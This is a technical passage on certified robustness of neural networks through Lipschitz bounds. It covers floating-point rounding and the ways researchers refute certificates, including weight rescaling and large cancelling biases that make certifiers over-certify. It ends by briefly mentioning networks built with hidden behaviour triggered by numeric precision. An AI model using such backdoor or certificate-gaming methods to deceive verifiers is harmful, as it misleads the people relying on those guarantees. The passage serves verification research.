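If the certificate relies on the product of norms, plain ReLU networks cannot represent some functions with a tight bound. The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 1, but a ReLU network must represent it as $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$ or something similar. The two weight matrices each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. A network whose layers all have norm 1 can represent only $|x|/2$ this way. This happens because the ReLU discards the negative half of its input, and orthogonal matrices cannot restore the lost norm.

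MaxMin avoids this because sorting two numbers preserves the length of the pair. A MaxMin network can compute $|x|$ by mapping $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting the pair, and dividing the difference of the two results by $\sqrt2$. Each step has Lipschitz constant 1. Residual layers, which add their input to their output, solve the problem for ReLU too. The function $x - 2\max(x,0)$ equals $-|x|$, and it is the simplest case of a residual layer whose constant is 1 by construction. Brau and colleagues report a proof that residual ReLU networks of constant 1 can approximate every scalar function of constant 1 on a bounded region. It is not known whether the same holds for several outputs at once, which a classifier with many classes requires. MaxMin and ReLU networks are still piecewise linear, so Leino's limit at sharp corners applies to them.

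Convolutions are more restricted. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel filter on images that wrap around at the edges preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. An averaging filter, for example, does not preserve lengths because it weakens a fine checkerboard pattern. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts and relies on its orthogonal matrices, which mix channels, for the rest of the computation.

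A network built for l2 also gives guarantees in other norms, though weaker ones. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an l2 ball of radius 108/255 contains every l-infinity perturbation up to about 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt network, trained with generated data, certifies 55.8% of images at that l2 radius. This is slightly more than Han and Kim's 52.0% at $2/255$, but less than the 58.3% that certified training for l-infinity achieves with a far smaller network.

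On ImageNet, training for certified robustness still lowers ordinary accuracy substantially. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255. When trained for a radius of 1, it classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4% at that radius. Limited network capacity seems to explain part of the loss. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the network's width raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

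## Do the guarantees hold in floating-point arithmetic and beyond ReLU networks?

The proofs behind certified radii assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. In the common 32-bit format, float32, one operation can have a relative error of up to $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. Rounding errors in either the network or the program that computes the certificate can make a certified radius too large. Spectral norms add further error because programs can only approximate them.

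### Spectral norms from below and above

Power iteration, the usual way to compute spectral norms, repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $M^\top M$ and estimates the norm of $M$ as $\|Mv\|_2/\|v\|_2$. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so any error makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with $M_0 = M$ and computes $M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k$. Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

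$$\|M\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

Suppose the first layer has the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and the margin is $\max(3x_1,0)-1$. At $x=(2/3,\,0)$ the margin is 1 and the true radius is $1/3$. The output row has norm 1, so the Lipschitz bound is the first layer's norm. Power iteration in the table starts from $(0.1,\,1)$.

| Steps | Power iteration | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
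| 0 | 1.04 | 0.963 | 3.16 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.467 | 3.01 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 0.336 | 3.00006 | 0.333327 |

Every radius from power iteration is too large. The error soon becomes small, but if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch, power iteration may never find the norm. For the first matrix of the three-neuron example, starting from $(1,-1)$ gives $\sqrt2$ at every step, while the norm is 2. The product with the last layer's norm is then 3.46 instead of 4.90. This is still a valid bound, because the exact global constant is 3.16, but only because the product of the true norms is so loose.

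Gram iteration takes more computation than power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. A certifier that uses a global bound runs Gram iteration once per network. One that uses a local product would have to run it again for every image, because the deleted rows and columns differ between images.

### Rounding in the certificate

Rounding errors can make a certified radius invalid even when its formula is exact. The true l2 radius of a linear classifier $w\cdot x+b$ is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, computed radii in floating point and searched for adversarial examples just inside them. Their attack moves straight toward the decision boundary until it reaches the edge of the certified ball, then tries many nearby floating-point values.

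The attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23% for a linear MNIST classifier, and on up to 15% for a neural network whose radii came from a conservative verifier. These rates count a perturbation as inside the ball if its length, also computed in floating point, does not exceed the radius. When Jin and colleagues required a proved upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the attack still succeeded on some inputs, but less often.

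Subtracting a small constant from each radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues show that attacks can still succeed after subtracting 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic with outward rounding, where each operation returns a lower limit rounded down and an upper limit rounded up. The lower limit on the margin divided by the upper limit on $L$ cannot exceed the exact quotient. The drawback is that every operation has to compute two results.

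Local bounds also need outward rounding for the pre-activation limits. If a neuron's true upper limit is 0.00000001 and the program rounds it to zero, the program treats the neuron as always off and omits its slope from the bound. The effect on the margin is usually tiny, because the neuron's output never exceeds 0.00000001 in the ball, but large weights in later layers can magnify it.

Many current verifiers do not account for rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT among those that assume real arithmetic throughout, and names PyRAT as one that rounds outward.

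### A formally verified certifier

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Tobler and colleagues examined the published program for GloRo and found three flaws:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before normalizing it during power iteration. If a layer has very small weights, this shrinks the vector at every step, and the computed norm comes out too small.
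- It certifies any output whose scores are all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on a decision boundary.
- Some weights are so small that rounding turns the Lipschitz bound into zero, and the program then certifies everything.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw by repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinarily trained MNIST network and doubling those of the last. This left the network's predictions essentially unchanged, but the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

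This matters most when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. On three networks that the same researchers trained with GloRo in the usual way, the program's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points above the sound value. The flaws therefore give little reason to doubt the published GloRo results.

Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier's proof covers the Gram iteration, square roots rounded up, the product of norms and the final comparison with the margins. It takes a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions to avoid uncontrolled rounding. After each Gram step, it cuts the entries to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions short and adds a bound on the resulting error.

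Computing the norms took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying one output took about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was 95.4% on MNIST at radius 0.3, but only 36.0% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. The CIFAR-10 result is due more to the network than to the certifier. The certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the proof assumes the network runs in real arithmetic.

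### Rounding in the network

If we add a bias of 100 million to neurons 1 and 2 in the three-neuron example, the two biases cancel in real arithmetic because the neurons' output weights are $1$ and $-1$. The margin at $x_0$ is still 1 and the true radius is still 0.5. But float32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the pre-activations 100,000,001.5 and 100,000,000.5 both round to 100,000,000. The computed margin is then 0, and the program cannot distinguish the two classes.

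A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding makes the network's output jump, as in Goodfellow's staircase, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) observed such jumps while every ReLU kept its state, and used them to refute MIPVerify, an exact verifier. They dimmed a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, took the worst image in the allowed range, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding flipped the prediction. They also found that different ways of computing the same convolution usually produce different rounding errors, so each implementation has to be attacked separately.

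A Lipschitz certificate usually overestimates the network's slope, which leaves some slack for rounding error that an exact verifier lacks. Murray tested whether this slack is enough, using the verified certifier and its three networks. In principle it is not, because a search found 30 false certificates for each network, though only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, the search found no certified test image with a differently classified 8-bit image nearby.

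However, certificates can be wrong if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. On similarly altered networks, the search refuted 204 certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

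### A check that allows for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding error separately. If $\hat m_j(x)$ is the margin that the program computes, the new condition for radius $r$ is

$$\hat m_j(x) - L_j\,r - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

$E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it at every point in the ball. The proof uses $E_{\text{centre}}$ to go from the computed margin at $x$ to the exact one, applies the Lipschitz bound to get the exact margin at the perturbed input, and then uses $E_{\text{ball}}$ to return to the computed margin there. $L_j$ only has to be valid in the ball, so a local Lipschitz bound is enough.

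The error bounds accumulate from layer to layer. Each layer can multiply the error from the previous layer by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding errors that grow with the number of inputs to the layer and the size of the values it handles. A separate test rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the floating-point format.

For the original three-neuron network with an l2 ball of radius 0.5, the two error terms add up to about 0.000006. With the local slope bound of 2, the certified radius falls from 0.5 to about 0.499997. With the biases of 100 million, the error terms add up to about 200, far more than the margin, so the check returns no certificate.

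The table shows certified accuracy on four of the six networks Murray tested. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses measured values in place of some worst-case limits.

| Data | l2 radius | Real arithmetic | Float32 | Float32 with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
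| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

A network with the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network lost less than one point on handwritten characters, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius. The input vector is about 207 times as long as the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times as long for the handwritten characters.

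Methods that bound scores through linear relaxation can lose more to rounding. GPUPoly, one such method, certified 41.3% on the same CIFAR-10 network when Murray ignored float32 rounding, and 3.0% when he accounted for most of it. Its task was also easier, because its l-infinity box lies inside the l2 ball.

The new check takes milliseconds per input. Running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with a proved limit on its rounding error, cuts the norm calculation for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 20 seconds. Murray verified the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that performs the check.

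Allowing for rounding errors eliminates no certificates on these networks in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the check certifies nothing. The theory also assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately to the nearest value, but many graphics processors combine operations or use reduced precision.

### Smooth activations

A network with smooth activations has no activation regions, because its slope changes continuously. Local bounds instead use the range of each neuron's derivative over the ball, as RecurJac and the local semidefinite programs do. Exact methods that rely on finitely many slopes, such as LipBaB, do not work on these networks.

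Global bounds need only the activation function's largest derivative, which is 0.25 for the sigmoid. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used 1 instead. Certificates based on 1 are still valid, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers the product of layer constants would be about a million times larger than with 0.25.

GELU, a common activation in language models, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its derivative ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. Because the derivative can exceed 1, a GELU layer can slightly increase the distance between two inputs, which a ReLU never does. Methods that assume non-negative derivatives also need an extra case for GELU. Computing a smooth activation introduces additional rounding error, which Murray's check does not yet cover.

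### Pooling, residual connections and normalization

For max-pooling, the activation pattern has to record which input in each window is the largest. If one input stays between 2 and 3 throughout the ball and the others stay below 1.5, that input is always the largest, and the layer outputs it unchanged. If several inputs could be the largest, a sound bound has to account for each of them.

A residual block computes $x + F(x)$, so its slope is the identity matrix plus the slope of $F$. Luo and colleagues prove a sum rule that bounds the block's Lipschitz constant by $1 + L_F$. This bound can be very loose. If $F(x) = -x/2$, the exact constant is 0.5, but the rule gives 1.5. Ten such blocks in a row have an exact constant of about 0.001 and a bound of about 58. Methods that track each slope entry can add the identity before taking absolute values, which preserves the cancellation.

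Batch normalization causes little difficulty after training. It subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, so it is a linear function plus a constant, and one can merge it into the neighbouring weight matrix.

Layer normalization is harder because it divides by the standard deviation of its inputs. If the inputs are nearly equal, a small change in them can change the output a lot. Programs usually add a small number, often $10^{-5}$, to the variance to avoid division by zero. With $10^{-5}$, the layer's global l2 Lipschitz constant before any learned scaling is $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 316$.

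A local bound can be far smaller. Suppose the layer receives 100 values with a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation changes them by at most 1 in l2. The standard deviation can fall by at most $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so it is still at least 0.9, and the local constant is at most $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain self-attention layers. Each layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each token with a weighted average. The layer computes the weights by applying a softmax to dot products between tokens. Brau and colleagues note that most standard layers have a finite global Lipschitz constant, but attention does not.

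A case with three tokens of one number each shows why. Let the tokens be $t$, $a$ and $-a$, and leave out the trained matrices. The new value of the first token is

$$\frac{t\,e^{t^2} + a\,e^{ta} - a\,e^{-ta}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ta} + e^{-ta}}.$$

At $t=0$ all three weights are $1/3$ and the value is 0. The slope with respect to $t$ at this point is

$$\frac{1 + 2a^2}{3},$$

which is 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$. With $a = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its new value from 0 to about 5.8. Since $a$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant covers all inputs.

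The slope grows because a change in $t$ shifts the weights at a rate proportional to $a$, and the shifted weights multiply values of size $a$. The softmax alone does not cause this growth, since its $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is $1/2$.

If the three tokens lie between $-B$ and $B$, the slope of the first new value with respect to $t$ is at most $1.5B^2+1$. A certificate for a network with ordinary dot-product attention therefore needs a local bound or some mechanism that keeps the tokens bounded. Layer normalization before attention keeps them bounded, but its own Lipschitz constant is large when its input values are nearly equal.

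### What does a certificate cover?

A certificate applies to one input, one norm, one radius and one fixed set of weights. Each new image needs its own check, even if certified accuracy on a test set is high.

Neither l2 nor l-infinity distance matches human judgement of small changes well. If a white vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels high moves sideways by one pixel, 40 pixels switch between black and white. The l2 distance between the two images is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, about four times the largest radius that researchers commonly certify on MNIST.

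The certified radius also depends on the units of the input. If a program divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 before passing them to the network, a radius of 0.1 at the network's input corresponds to 0.025 in the original pixel values.

Further training or rounding the weights to 8 bits changes the network and invalidates the old certificate. One can sometimes transfer the certificate by proving a bound on how much the margin changes anywhere in the ball and subtracting that bound from the old margin. Otherwise, one has to compute a new certificate.

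The same network can produce different scores if the number format or order of summation changes. Murray describes networks that other researchers built with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or summation order. A certificate that allows for rounding must therefore specify the arithmetic it assumes, and it applies only when the network is run with arithmetic that satisfies those assumptions.
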